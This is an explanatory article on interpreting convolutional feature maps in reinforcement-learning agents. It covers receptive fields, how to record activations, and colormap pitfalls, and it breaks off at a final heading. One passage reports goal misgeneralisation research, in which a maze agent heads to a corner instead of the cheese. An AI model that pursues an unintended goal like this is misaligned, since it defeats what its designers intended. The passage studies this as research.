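# Reading convolutional feature maps in reinforcement-learning agents

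## What a feature map is and which networks produce them

A feature map is a grid of numbers, viewable as a small picture, that one part of a neural network computes from an image. Convolutional networks produce feature maps by sliding small blocks of weights across an image, then pass the maps on to further layers. Many programs that learn to play video games from the screen alone begin with convolutional layers. These programs receive no list of walls, coins or enemies, so any information about those objects that affects their behaviour has to pass through the convolutional layers first. Feature maps are therefore a natural place to look for that information.

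### Agents that learn from the screen

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each time step the agent receives an observation, which in these games is an image, and picks an action such as a button press. The environment returns a new observation and a number, the reward. Training adjusts the network's weights so that the agent collects more reward over time. Later rewards usually count for slightly less than immediate ones. With a typical discount factor of 0.999 per step, a coin worth 10 points that is 100 steps away counts for 10 × 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.05.

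The policy is the agent's rule for acting, normally a probability for each action given the observation. The value function estimates the discounted reward still to come. Actor-critic agents compute both, often from the same convolutional layers, with the policy as actor and the value function as critic. A deep Q-network instead outputs one number per action, an estimate of the total future reward if the agent takes that action now, and the agent normally takes the action with the highest number.

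Most of the examples come from Atari games, a maze game, CoinRun and Sokoban. Atari 2600 games have long been a standard benchmark for reinforcement learning. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Ms Pac-Man is a chase through a labyrinth, and BeamRider is a shooting game. The agent observes a stack of four successive greyscale frames, because a single frame does not show the ball's direction or speed.

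The maze game and CoinRun both belong to Procgen, a suite of 16 games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. A program generates the levels, so an agent trained on enough of them cannot rely on memorised routes. In the maze game, a mouse moves up, down, left or right to find a single piece of cheese in mazes of 3×3 to 25×25 squares. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) changed the game so that the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. When they then placed it at random, the agent still went to the corner. They call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations.

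CoinRun is a platform game in which the player starts at the far left and has to get past saws, pacing enemies and chasms to reach a coin at the far right. An early release showed the player's velocity as two shaded squares in the top left of each observation. The Procgen release removed them, so a bright spot in that corner of a feature map could be a response to the velocity squares only in the early release.

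Sokoban is a warehouse puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there and the level is lost. The game therefore rewards planning several moves ahead. The Sokoban agents whose feature maps researchers have studied have recurrent networks, which carry activations from one time step to the next.

### One convolution by hand

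Suppose a 4×4-pixel greyscale image, with 0 for black and 1 for white, contains a vertical white bar three pixels tall. The filter is a 2×2 block of weights, with −1 in the left column and +1 in the right. It starts at the top left corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds the four products to give one activation. It then moves one pixel to the right and repeats the calculation, continuing row by row until it has covered the image.

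```
image        filter      sums          after ReLU
0 0 1 0      -1  1       0  2 -2       0 2 0
0 0 1 0      -1  1       0  2 -2       0 2 0
0 0 1 0                  0  1 -1       0 1 0
0 0 0 0
```

In the middle of the top row, the filter covers a black column and then the bar, so the sum is 0 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. One step further right, the bar lies under the negative weights, which gives −2. The network then applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), a function that replaces every negative number with zero. The last grid, drawn with larger numbers brighter, is a feature map. It shows a vertical line at the bar's left edge, dimmer at the bottom where the bar stops. The right edge is missing because its sums were negative. A map can therefore look quite different before and after the ReLU.

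In a real network, training sets the weights, and the layer adds a learned constant, the bias, to each sum. A layer also has many filters, and each produces its own grid, called a channel. A colour image has three channels, so a filter applied to it has separate weights for red, green and blue and adds the weighted values into one number per position. In later layers, a filter that receives 32 channels likewise combines all 32, which is one reason a deeper map is hard to trace back to anything simple in the image.

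The meaning of "feature map" varies. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), it means the whole output of a layer, with all its channels. It can also mean the activations of one channel for one input, a narrower sense that is more convenient for looking at pictures.

The stride is the distance the filter moves between positions. A stride of 2 gives a map about half as wide and half as high. In the example above, it would skip the middle column of positions, and the map would be blank after the ReLU even though the bar is still in the input. Padding is a border of extra pixels, usually zeros, around the input, which lets the filter work up to the edge. For an input n pixels wide, a filter of width k, padding p on each side and stride s, the map is (n + 2p − k)/s + 1 cells wide, rounded down.

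Pooling replaces each small window of a map with one number, such as its maximum or mean, which loses some information about where in the window the activation was. A residual block passes its input through two convolutions and adds the result to that input, channel by channel. A map taken after the block is therefore the sum of the block's input and the output of its own filters, and a reader cannot separate the two by looking at the map.

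### Receptive fields and the Atari network

The receptive field of an activation is the region of the input image that can affect it. In the example it is the 2×2 patch under the filter. For later layers it grows, and two rules are enough to follow it:

new field = old field + (kernel size − 1) × current step

new step = current step × stride

Kernel size is the width of the filter or pooling window. The step is the distance, in pixels of the original image, between neighbouring cells of the current map. For the image, field and step are both 1. The first rule holds because a new cell combines k neighbouring cells of the layer below. One of them contributes its whole field, and each of the other k − 1 extends the field by one step. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* derives the equivalent formula, which also shows that padding does not change the size of the field,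 although the field of a cell near the border lies partly on the padding.

The standard deep Q-network for Atari has three convolutional layers and no pooling. *Deep Q-Learning and Explainable AI* (Dammann, 2021) lists the network's kernels, strides and map sizes. The last two columns below follow from the two rules.

| Layer | Kernel | Stride | Output | Step (pixels) | Receptive field (pixels) |
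|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | – | – | 84×84×4 | 1 | 1 |
| Convolution 1 | 8×8 | 4 | 20×20×32 | 4 | 1 + 7 × 1 = 8 |
| Convolution 2 | 4×4 | 2 | 9×9×64 | 8 | 8 + 3 × 4 = 20 |
| Convolution 3 | 3×3 | 1 | 7×7×64 | 8 | 20 + 2 × 8 = 36 |

The third number in each output is the number of channels, so the first layer produces 32 feature maps of 20×20 cells. In the last convolutional layer, each cell has a receptive field 36 pixels wide and neighbouring cells are 8 pixels apart, so a row of seven cells spans exactly the 84-pixel width of the screen. Neighbouring cells share 28 of their 36 columns, so a single bright cell locates an object only roughly. The network then flattens the 7×7×64 grid into a list of 3,136 numbers, which feeds a layer of 512 units and then one output per action. These later layers have no spatial arrangement, so they can't be drawn as feature maps.

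A unit's receptive field is the largest region of the input that can influence it. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that most of the influence comes from only a fraction of this theoretical field, with a Gaussian profile that is strongest in the middle and fades outwards. This suggests that a typical cell in the last layer of the Atari network responds mainly to a region smaller than its 36-pixel field.

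### The maze and CoinRun networks

Procgen games need a larger network. When Cobbe and colleagues tried the small Atari design on them, it almost completely failed to train. Their default was the larger of the two networks in *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018), a paper mainly about spreading training over many machines. This network, now known by the paper's name, has 15 convolutional layers and 1.6 million parameters. It consists of three blocks, each with one convolution, a pooling step and two residual blocks. Each residual block has two convolutions, so each of the three main blocks has five.

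The maze agent uses a wider version of the IMPALA network. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained, with 15 convolutions and 3.5 million parameters. Its input is a 64×64 colour image, and the pooling step in each block halves the width and height of the maps, to 32×32, then 16×16, then 8×8. Mini and colleagues concentrated on the output of the first residual block in the second IMPALA block, about halfway through the network, which has 128 channels of 16×16 cells, or 32,768 activations per observation.

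These maps are coarser than the maze. The game lays out its mazes on a grid of 25×25 squares, so one cell of a 16×16 map corresponds to a patch about one and a half squares across. Each cell's receptive field is far wider. The standard IMPALA design uses 3×3 convolutions and 3×3 pooling windows with a stride of 2, so the recursion gives a receptive field 45 pixels wide at this point, in an image only 64 pixels wide. A cell over the cheese may therefore be responding partly to distant walls.

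A smaller relative of this network plays the early release of CoinRun. To make it easier to inspect, its designers cut the convolutions to five: one of 7×7 with 16 channels, then four of 5×5 with 32 channels each. They also removed the residual connections, so that all information has to pass through every layer, and replaced maximum pooling with a smoother kind that combines the squares of the values in each 2×2 window. Pooling follows every convolution except the second. The convolutions feed two ordinary layers of 256 and 512 units, followed by ten outputs, one for the value function and nine for the actions. By the recursion, a cell of the third convolution has a field of 24 pixels. A cell of the fifth has a field of 78 pixels, wider than the 64-pixel image, so a cell near the middle of that map could in principle respond to anything on the screen.

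### Presence, meaning and use

Suppose that one map from a CoinRun agent is bright wherever there is a coin. The conclusion that the agent has a coin detector and steers by it combines three claims: that the layer contains information about the coin, that this channel represents coins, and that the agent uses it. The map provides different evidence for each claim.

Looking at a feature map works best for showing that a layer contains some piece of information. If the bright spot follows the coin through many different frames, the layer carries information about where the coin is. A blank map is much weaker evidence that the information is absent, since it may be spread thinly over several channels, none of which shows a recognizable pattern. A linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict a fact from all the activations together, is a better test of absence. Showing that the information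 is present also establishes little, because the input image already contains the coin's position and the first few layers would be unlikely to discard it.

It is harder to tell what a channel detects, because that depends on what else activates it. In the training levels that Langosco and colleagues used, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. A map that is bright at the coin in all of those levels could just as well come from a channel that detects the wall. More training levels would not distinguish the two, but levels with the coin somewhere else could. Dammann found a similar ambiguity in a Breakout agent. One first-layer map marked both the paddle and the boundaries of the bricks, so someone who looked only at the bottom of the screen might have called it a paddle detector. Dammann interpreted the filter as detecting horizontal parts of the screen, but cautioned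 that filters often respond to more than one thing.

A feature map shows very little about how the agent uses a channel, because the channel's effect on behaviour depends on later weights that play no part in producing the map. Researchers can test for an effect by setting the channel to zero (ablation) or replacing its activations with ones recorded on another input (resampling), then checking whether the agent's output changes. Mini and colleagues picked out 11 of the 128 channels by eye because their maps seemed to track the cheese, then swapped in activations from other mazes to see whether the mouse's next move depended on those channels.

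A claim that an agent uses a channel should also specify which output the channel affects. Langosco and colleagues compared their CoinRun agent's value estimates on 950 images and found them much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, with no discernible difference between images with and without a visible coin. They then made the end wall permeable. The value estimates were highest when the player was touching the wall, but in all 114 cases where the player reached it, the policy kept moving the player right, through the wall. In such an agent, a channel that responds to the end wall could affect the value estimate a good deal but hardly affect where the player goes.

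## Recording activations and choosing colours for them

To draw a feature map, a researcher runs the network on an observation, copies one layer's output and assigns a colour to each number. The same numbers from one channel can look like a plan of the maze or a single dot on a black square, depending on the range of colours.

### Where in the network to record

A layer's output is a tensor, which here means a stack of grids, one per channel. Deep learning libraries let the user attach a function called a hook to a layer, and the hook copies the tensor every time the network runs. In the standard Atari network a ReLU follows each convolution, so each layer has two places to record. The maze agent's IMPALA network has more, because its first ReLU comes only after the pooling step, inside the residual block. These are some of the recording points in the first of its three main blocks:

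| Recording point | Channels and map size | Negative values possible? |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 64 of 64×64 | Yes |
| Maximum pooling | 64 of 32×32 | Yes |
| First ReLU in the residual block | 64 of 32×32 | No |
| Sum at the end of the residual block | 64 of 32×32 | Yes |

A map recorded before the ReLU shows both what raises a channel's activation and what lowers it. Cells at −0.1 and −5 look different in this map, but the ReLU sets both to zero, so a convolution that receives only the ReLU's output gets the same value for each. The pre-ReLU map is therefore better for working out what pattern a filter matches, and the post-ReLU map is better for working out what information the next convolution receives.

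The residual sum is a special case because its negative values can affect later layers. The network sends the sum through a ReLU into the next convolution, but also adds it unchanged to the output of the next residual block. If that block outputs 5 at two cells where the sum is 0 and −3, the results are 5 and 2. A drawing that shows every negative value as blank therefore leaves out information that the network keeps.

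Some software performs the ReLU "in place", overwriting the convolution's output in memory. A hook that stores only a reference to that tensor then ends up with post-ReLU values labelled as pre-ReLU. This is the likely cause if a tensor labelled pre-ReLU has no negative values in any channel. Copying the values as soon as the hook runs prevents the problem.

It is also better to save the activations as numbers than as finished pictures, because finding the right colours often takes a few attempts. The layer that Mini and colleagues focused on has 32,768 activations per observation, or about 131 kilobytes at four bytes each, so 2,500 frames take up a manageable 330 megabytes or so.

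The usual layout is a grid of small pictures, one per channel, such as 8 rows of 16 for a layer with 128 channels. Each channel should keep the same place from frame to frame, with its number printed beside it, so that a reader can follow it over time. The observation should appear next to the grid, in the version that the network received. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Trim and Grayston, 2024), a follow-up to Mini and colleagues' work on the maze agent, the game produced 512×512-pixel images, which were shrunk to 64×64 in preprocessing. A reader who compares the maps with the larger image may look for details that never reached the network.

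The preprocessing also rearranged the axes of the image. It is easy to swap rows and columns by mistake at this step, and the result still looks like a maze, but reflected across its diagonal. A test observation with the mouse in the top right corner reveals the swap, because the mouse's spot then appears at the bottom left.

### Which frames to record

Frames from an agent's own play include only the situations that the agent gets into. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) describes an example from Seaquest, an Atari game in which the player steers a submarine, shoots fish and has to surface for oxygen. The researchers trained three agents with each of several algorithms. For three of the algorithms, all the agents dived to the bottom and shot fish until the oxygen ran out. Recordings of these agents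 contain no frames of a submarine refilling its oxygen, so a channel that responded only to refilling would look dead. Other agents did surface, and because all the agents take the same kind of input, a researcher can show one agent the frames from another's game.

Rare events need a deliberate search. One filter in another Seaquest agent responded to blinking objects, and the submarine and its oxygen gauge blink only when oxygen is low. If an event occupies 1% of play, a random sample of 50 frames has about a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of missing it. With 300 frames, the chance falls to about 5%. These figures assume independent frames, but consecutive frames are nearly identical, so the sample should be spread over many games. Low scores, lost lives and the ends of levels are good places to look for more frames.

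Varied frames also help to separate things that usually appear together, such as the cheese and the top right corner in the maze agent's training levels. Useful examples are frames with the cheese elsewhere and pairs of frames that are identical except for the cheese.

### Difference maps

Suppose a channel's activations are 0.2 on the floor of a maze and 0.8 on the walls, and adding a piece of cheese raises the activation at one floor cell from 0.2 to 0.7. That cell is hard to notice in the map with cheese because it looks almost the same as a wall. Subtracting the map without cheese from the map with cheese gives 0.5 at that cell and zero everywhere else, so the difference shows only the effect of the cheese.

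For the first convolution, before any ReLU, this subtraction has an exact meaning. If x and x′ are the pixels under the filter in the two frames, w the weights and b the bias, the difference is

(Σ w·x′ + b) − (Σ w·x + b) = Σ w·(x′ − x)

Everything that the two frames share drops out, including the bias, and what remains is the filter's response to the changed pixels alone.

In later layers the difference also depends on the surroundings, because a ReLU sets negative sums to zero. If the cheese raises a sum from −3 to −1, both values become zero and the difference disappears. If it raises the sum from −1 to 2, the difference after the ReLU is 2 instead of 3. At every depth of a purely convolutional network, a cell whose receptive field contains none of the changed pixels has a difference of exactly zero. In the layer that Mini and colleagues studied, however, a receptive field is 45 pixels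 wide in a 64-pixel image, so the effect can spread widely. Because the effect depends on the surroundings, a researcher should repeat the comparison in several mazes.

Pairs are easy to make in the maze game. Trim and Grayston built an interactive tool for designing mazes, and in one test they ran the network on a maze with the cheese removed. Atari games are harder to alter. Such and colleagues point out that changing the rules would mean programming in the console's assembly language, but that the observations can be distorted. For example, a researcher can paint out an enemy, as long as the edit covers all four frames of the stack and matches the background. Otherwise the difference map will show the edges of the patch. For a network with memory, both runs should also start from the same internal state, or the difference will include the effects of their different histories.

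A difference map removes everything that the two frames have in common, however strongly the channel responds to it. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Neuwirth and Riley, 2021) describes a similar problem with subtracting input frames. Its Pong agent used a network with no convolutional layers and received the difference between successive frames as input. A paddle that stood still vanished from the input, as did a slow ball when the game drew it on the same pixels twice. In a difference map, a channel that is at 6.0 on every wall and changes by 0.1 at the cheese would look like a cheese detector. The difference map therefore needs at least one of the original maps beside it, with the values stated.

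### Watching activations during play

The Atari Zoo, the collection of agents and software that Such and colleagues released, can produce animations that show whether a bright spot follows an object, which a still picture cannot. The game appears in colour on the left, and the right side shows, from top to bottom, the processed observations, the activations of the three convolutional layers, the activations of the fully connected layer and the network's final outputs. All of them change together as the agent plays. The design follows an earlier tool for image classifiers, which displayed a network's activations live as it responded to different images.

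In a Seaquest animation, the brightest unit in the third convolutional layer of one agent visibly tracked the submarine. To check this, Such and colleagues used a second tool, the image-patch finder. It runs many observations through the network, stores one filter's maps and ranks them by their highest activation. For each of the top maps, it finds the cell with that activation and uses that cell's receptive field to cut out the corresponding patch of the screen. The top patches for this filter contained the submarine.

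The animation shows everything the channel does during a game, including its weaker responses, but the viewer has to notice the pattern. The patch finder doesn't depend on the viewer spotting a pattern during play, but it uses only the strongest activations, so it could show only submarines even if the filter also responded moderately to fish. Such and colleagues found no comparable unit in the agents from two evolutionary algorithms, which improve a network by mutation and selection. Activations in those agents seemed more distributed, but this was judged by eye, and a pattern spread over many channels is hard to notice in an animation.

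The Zoo covers 55 games, with at least three training runs per game for the algorithms that Such and colleagues ran themselves. For each saved model, it includes 2,500 time steps of play with the screen images, observations, console memory and hidden-layer activations, so someone can study the maps without running the agent. It also includes networks saved before training, which are useful for comparison because a filter with random weights can also produce a recognisable picture of the screen.

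### Sequential, diverging and rainbow colormaps

A sequential colormap runs in one direction, for example from black to white or from pale to dark blue. A diverging colormap has a neutral colour in the middle, such as white, and a different colour towards each end, so readers can see at a glance which side of the midpoint a value lies on. Rainbow colormaps, such as the commonly used jet, pass through many hues, usually from blue through green and yellow to red.

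A colormap is perceptually uniform if equal steps in the data look equally large. Researchers measure this with formulas that estimate how different two colours look to a typical viewer. *The misuse of colour in science communication* (Crameri, Shephard and Heron, 2020) estimates the distortion from the jet colormap at more than 7% of the displayed range. Jet has a broad green region in which changes are hard to see, and a bright yellow that catches the eye although it is neither at the middle nor at the end of the scale. A smooth slope in the data can therefore appear to have a sharp edge. Jet's colours also have no natural order, so a viewer has to check the colour bar to see whether green is higher than yellow.

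Crameri and colleagues recommend uniform colormaps whose lightness changes steadily, such as viridis, which runs from dark purple through green to yellow. For data that fall on both sides of a central value such as zero, they recommend a diverging colormap. This advice is based largely on colour measurements, and experiments with people reading images have had more mixed results.

### Experiments on reading colormaps

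Several experiments support the case against rainbow colour maps. *Rainbows Revisited* (Reda and Szafir, 2020) cites one by Liu and Heer, who found jet generally inaccurate for judging how far apart two colours lie on the scale. It also cites an experiment in which doctors diagnosed heart disease much less accurately from rainbow images of arteries than from images in diverging colours. Reda and Szafir suspected that such results might not apply to tasks that involve judging whole patterns, so they designed a test of that kind.

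They showed each participant four colour-coded images at a time. Three were random samples from one statistical distribution and the fourth was a sample from a slightly different one. Because of the random sampling, all four looked different, and the participant had to pick the image that did not belong. There were 180 participants, who each did 88 trials with four of the twelve colormaps in the study. Guessing would have given 25% correct answers. The averages were:

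| Type of colormap | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Rainbow | 69.1% |
| Sequential with several hues, such as viridis | 67.4% |
| Diverging | 66.2% |
| Sequential with a single hue | 63.3% |

Rainbow colormaps did significantly better than diverging and single-hue ones. Reda and Szafir think this is because people divide a colourful image into patches they can name, such as "the red part", and then compare the sizes and positions of the patches. The number of distinct colour names in a colormap predicted accuracy better than its type did.

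A colormap that makes differences easier to see might also make people see differences that are not there. In a second experiment, with 60 participants, half of the sets contained no odd image. The rainbow colormap did not lead to significantly more false alarms than the others. A diverging colormap from blue to red led to more false alarms than viridis, but it also helped people find more of the real differences.

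In *Rainbow Colormaps*, Reda later tested whether the advantage of colourful maps comes with a drawback. Each set now had six images, including two odd ones, one that differed in its overall distribution and one that differed in the shape of some small, faint features. Reda had used a preliminary study to make the two about equally easy to find in viridis when each appeared alone. Participants could choose only one image, and the analysis included 68 participants. With jet, 87.2% of the correct choices were the image with the different overall distribution. The share was 77.8% for a diverging colormap from blue to orange, 59.6% for viridis and 50.2% for a plain blue scale. Reda then repeated the experiment with three colormaps that had nearly the same steady increase in lightness but different numbers of hues. Participants again favoured the overall difference more with the more colourful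 colormaps, so uneven lightness was probably not the cause.

In Reda's third experiment, 70 people could switch between the blue scale and the blue-orange one. Half of them switched often, and they found the odd image in 63.7% of trials, compared with 38.3% for the rest. Part of that gap may reflect effort, because participants chose whether to switch, and those who did also spent longer on each trial. Switching is still a sensible habit, because it takes almost no time with saved activations.

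Comparing one channel across several mazes is quite similar to Reda and Szafir's task, so a colourful map may well help there. But the images in the experiments were smooth fields 200 pixels across, while a feature map may have 16×16 cells, and a reader often wants to know how strong a single cell is compared with the rest. For that, order and even steps matter more. A uniform sequential colormap is a good default for activations that cannot be negative, and a more colourful one can be useful for a second look.

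*Rainbow Colormaps Are Not All Bad* (Ware, Stone and Szafir, 2023) argues that avoiding rainbow colour maps has become a dogma, and that careful design can remove the uneven hues and erratic lightness of the classic versions. It also suggests placing particular hues at key values so that readers can identify those values by colour. In a feature map, one could reserve a hue for activations above a threshold that matters in a later test.

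Expertise may not protect a reader from the effects of colour. Christen, Brugger and Fabrikant (2021), in *Susceptibility of domain experts to color manipulation*, showed brain scans and maps in four colour scales to neuroimaging experts, experts in geographic visualisation and lay people, with 134 in each group. The neuroimaging experts varied more than the other groups in how far they trusted the brain scans as evidence. Christen and colleagues conclude that colour influences experts more than novices, though the groups did not differ significantly in how they ranked the scans from healthy to dead.

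### The argument for a diverging colormap

Trim and Grayston used a diverging colormap, with green for higher activation, to draw their maze agent's first-layer maps, which mostly highlighted walls, paths and corners. They argue that it makes subtle variations easier to detect and brings out both high and low areas, whereas a sequential colormap emphasises one end. They did not test this against a sequential colormap.

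There is a good case for using a diverging colormap for this layer, because its output comes before any ReLU and contains negative values, making zero a natural midpoint. The vertical bar from the first worked example had positive sums at one edge and negative sums at the other. A greyscale from −2 to 2 would show the empty background as mid-grey, with one edge lighter and the other darker. A diverging colormap centred on zero leaves the background white and gives each edge its own colour, so the reader can easily see where the filter's pattern is present and where its opposite is. Difference maps benefit too, since their values are also positive or negative around a meaningful zero.

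The claim about subtle variations is weaker. *Ten Simple Rules for Better Figures* compares three drawings of a signal whose ripples become finer towards one side. The diverging and rainbow versions hide the finest ripples, which are easier to see in the sequential purple version. One likely reason is that people see fine detail mainly through differences in lightness, and a diverging colormap uses each lightness twice, once on either side of the midpoint. Reda also found that the blue-orange colormap drew people's attention towards the overall pattern and away from small, faint features. That colormap would suit someone looking for the layout of the walls, but it is a poor choice for finding a faint response to the cheese. Failing to see such a response in it would be weak evidence that there is none.

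There is little reason to use a diverging colormap after a ReLU, because there are no negative activations to distinguish from positive ones. Plotting software typically stretches the colormap from the lowest value to the highest, which puts the neutral colour halfway between them, at a value with no significance for the network. Cells with zero activation then get the most intense "low" colour.

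### One channel drawn five ways

In this example, a channel has 16×16 cells and is recorded after a ReLU. Activations are near 0.2 on the floor of the maze, near 0.8 on the walls, and 6.0 in the single cell at the goal. The table gives the colour of each in five drawings. For the sequential drawings, which use a greyscale, the percentage is how far the colour is from black towards white. For the diverging ones, it is how far the colour is from white towards full purple or full green.

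| Drawing | Floor (0.2) | Walls (0.8) | Goal (6.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, 0 to 6 | 3% | 13% | 100% |
| Sequential, clipped at the 99th percentile | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Sequential, 0 to 6, square root | 18% | 37% | 100% |
| Diverging, centred at 3 | 93% purple | 73% purple | 100% green |
| Diverging, centred at 0, −6 to 6 | 3% green | 13% green | 100% green |

In the first drawing, the goal is a white dot on a nearly black square. Someone who saw only this picture would probably call the channel a goal detector and miss that it responds four times as strongly to walls as to floor. The jet colour map would make the reading even less reliable, because an error of 7% of this range is 0.42, and walls and floor differ by only 0.6.

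Clipping is a common way to stop a few extreme values from using up the whole colour scale. The software finds the value below which 99% of the cells lie and gives everything above it the brightest colour. Here the top 1% of the 256 cells is about three cells, the goal and the two brightest wall cells, so the limit falls at about 0.8. The picture now shows the layout of the maze clearly, but the goal is as white as the walls, so readers can't see that it has the strongest activation.

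The clipping limit is also sensitive to how many cells respond to the goal. If three cells responded instead of one, the usual percentile formula, which interpolates between neighbouring values, would put the limit at about 3.1. With four cells, the limit would be 6.0 and nothing would be clipped. The same percentile setting can therefore hide the goal in one frame and the walls in the next. It helps to show clipped cells in a colour that appears nowhere else on the scale, such as red on a greyscale.

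In the third drawing, the colour depends on the square root of each activation. This compresses the high values, so that floor, walls and goal are all distinct, but brightness is no longer proportional to activation. The goal's activation is 7.5 times as high as a wall's, but its colour is less than three times as far along the scale, so the colour bar has to show the original values.

With the diverging colormap centred at 3, almost the entire map is a strong purple, and the floor, where the channel hardly responds, is the strongest purple. White stands for 3, a value that no cell has. A reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that the channel is suppressed on the floor. Centred at 0, the same colormap avoids this problem. It works like a sequential scale from white to green, with the purple half unused, and the walls are as faint as in the first drawing. This version makes sense when the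 channel appears next to others that have negative values.

### Comparing channels and frames

Researchers usually look at dozens of channels together and have to decide whether to give each its own colour scale. Suppose one channel ranges from 0 to 0.02 and another from 0 to 6. If the software scales them separately, a cell at 0.01 in the first has the same colour as a cell at 3 in the second. The two channels look equally active, although the values in the second are 300 times as large. A channel that is almost dead can therefore show an intricate pattern.

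With a shared range from 0 to 6, the weak channel looks blank. Its highest value is a third of a per cent of the range, which is less than one of the 255 steps between black and white on an ordinary screen. This correctly shows that its activations are relatively small, but the channel may still be important, because a later layer could multiply them by large weights.

Both versions are worth drawing. Separate scaling is good for finding patterns, provided that each map's maximum appears beside it. A shared range shows which channels are active at all. If a channel's maximum over thousands of frames is close to zero, it may be better to leave its map blank and label it inactive than to scale up its values.

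The same problem arises over time. Suppose the software rescales every frame in an animation of the example channel. While the goal is out of sight, the maximum is 0.8 and the walls are white. When the goal appears, the maximum jumps to 6.0 and the walls drop to 13% of the scale. The goal seems to have suppressed the channel's response to the walls, even though those activations have not changed. To avoid this, every frame should use the same range, computed from the whole recording. Two frames being compared need a common range for the same reason.

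### Smoothing and colour blindness

A 16×16 map is tiny on a screen, so software has to enlarge it. The simplest method draws each cell as a uniform square. Many programs can also smooth the image by interpolating between the centres of neighbouring cells. Halfway between the goal at 6.0 and a floor cell at 0.2, such a program shows 3.1, an activation the network never produced. The single cell becomes a soft, round spot, which makes the goal's location in the map look more precise than a 16×16 grid allows.

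Smoothing can create new shapes. In the diverging colormap centred at 3, the interpolated value of 3.1 is almost white, so a pale ring appears around the green spot. In a rainbow colormap, a multicoloured halo appears around the goal. Someone unaware of the smoothing might mistake the ring for a response to the squares next to the goal. Square cells look cruder but are less misleading, especially when the map is overlaid on the observation. Each cell of a 16×16 map should then cover exactly 4×4 pixels of the 64×64 image.

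Crameri and colleagues cite a general estimate that about 8% of men and 0.5% of women have a colour-vision deficiency. The most common form makes red and green hard to tell apart. If a diverging colormap runs from red to an equally dark green, these readers may be unable to distinguish the highest activations from the lowest. Blue and orange are a safer pair. Rainbow colormaps cause similar trouble, and the experiments in their favour don't establish that they work for readers with colour-vision deficiencies, because Reda and Szafir screened participants for colour vision, as did Reda's later study.

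Converting a picture to greyscale is a quick way to check its colormap. A good sequential colormap keeps its order because its lightness rises or falls steadily. A diverging colormap, even one that is safe for colour-blind readers, loses the distinction between its two ends, so a feature map drawn with one also needs plus and minus signs or contour lines if people may print it in black and white.

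### What a caption should state

A reader can check a feature map only if the caption gives the settings behind it. These are the most important:

- the agent and the saved version of its network
- the layer, the channel number and the exact recording point, such as "after the ReLU" or "after the residual sum"
- the source of the frame and the reason for choosing it, and for a difference map what changed between the two frames and which one was subtracted
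- the colormap, the values at its ends and, if it is diverging, the value at its midpoint
- whether the range is the same for all channels and frames
- any clipping or square-root scaling, with the true maximum and the number of clipped cells
- the size of the map in cells and the method of enlargement

For the example channel, the details after the agent's name fit into a few lines: "Channel 12 of 128, after the ReLU. Frame chosen at random from 300 mazes. 16×16 cells, enlarged without smoothing. Greyscale from 0 (black) to 6 (white), the same for all channels. No clipping; maximum 6.0."

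## What first-layer maps show

The first convolution is the easiest layer to read because its filters act directly on the pixels. A reader can check whether the weights that produced a map account for its bright cells. In the agents below, these maps mostly show simple features such as edges, corners and patches of colour, and also motion if the agent receives several frames at once. A map that seems to be missing, or a filter with no visible pattern, is harder to interpret.

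### Walls, paths and corners in the maze agent

Before looking at the maze agent's first layer, Trim and Grayston expected its maps to pick out the walls, the paths, the cheese and the mouse. They found activations almost only at walls, paths and corners. No filter obviously activated around the mouse or the cheese, although each has a colour that appears nowhere else in the maze.

The maps look so simple because the filters are small. Each filter covers 3×3 pixels, and a maze square is about two and a half pixels wide, so an activation depends on roughly one square and the edges of its neighbours. That is enough to tell a straight wall from a corner, but not a dead end from a longer path. The cheese is easy to overlook among 64 maps because it fills at most about nine of the 4,096 cells in a map.

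The cheese can also be present in a combination of channels without standing out in any of them. Suppose two channels have these activations:

| | Floor | Wall | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Channel B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A − B | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Map A looks like a picture of the walls with one extra piece, the cheese, and map B looks like the walls alone. Neither looks like a cheese detector, but a filter in the next layer that adds A and subtracts B responds only to the cheese. The real network probably does something similar, because Trim and Grayston recovered both the mouse and the cheese from the first layer when they grouped its cells by their values in all 64 channels.

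The network's residual connections begin after the first convolution, so nothing bypasses it. If the deeper channels that Mini and colleagues picked out do respond to the cheese, the first layer must pass on information about it. The missing cheese map is therefore evidence that no single first-layer channel specialises in cheese, but not that the agent can't detect it.

### Colour patterns in CoinRun

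Researchers who analysed the early-release CoinRun agent in 2020 concluded that its low-level features seem to be mostly memorised colour configurations, which are small, fixed arrangements of coloured pixels that match the game's graphics. CoinRun generates a new layout for each level but builds it from the same few images. A filter that matches a few pixels of the coin will therefore work in every level, so the agent does not need to learn a more general idea of a coin during training.

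The researchers also tried activation maximisation, which adjusts an image of random noise until it strongly activates a chosen unit. This produced pictures comparable to those from a network trained on photographs for the first layer, but only featureless clouds of colour for a deeper layer. They think the agent relies on visual shortcuts that work on images from the game but give unpredictable results on other images. Retraining the agent with randomly generated graphics did not noticeably improve the pictures, so a lack of variety in the graphics may not be the whole explanation. Recolouring the coin slightly and checking whether the first-layer response disappears would test memorisation more directly.

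### How stacked frames reveal motion

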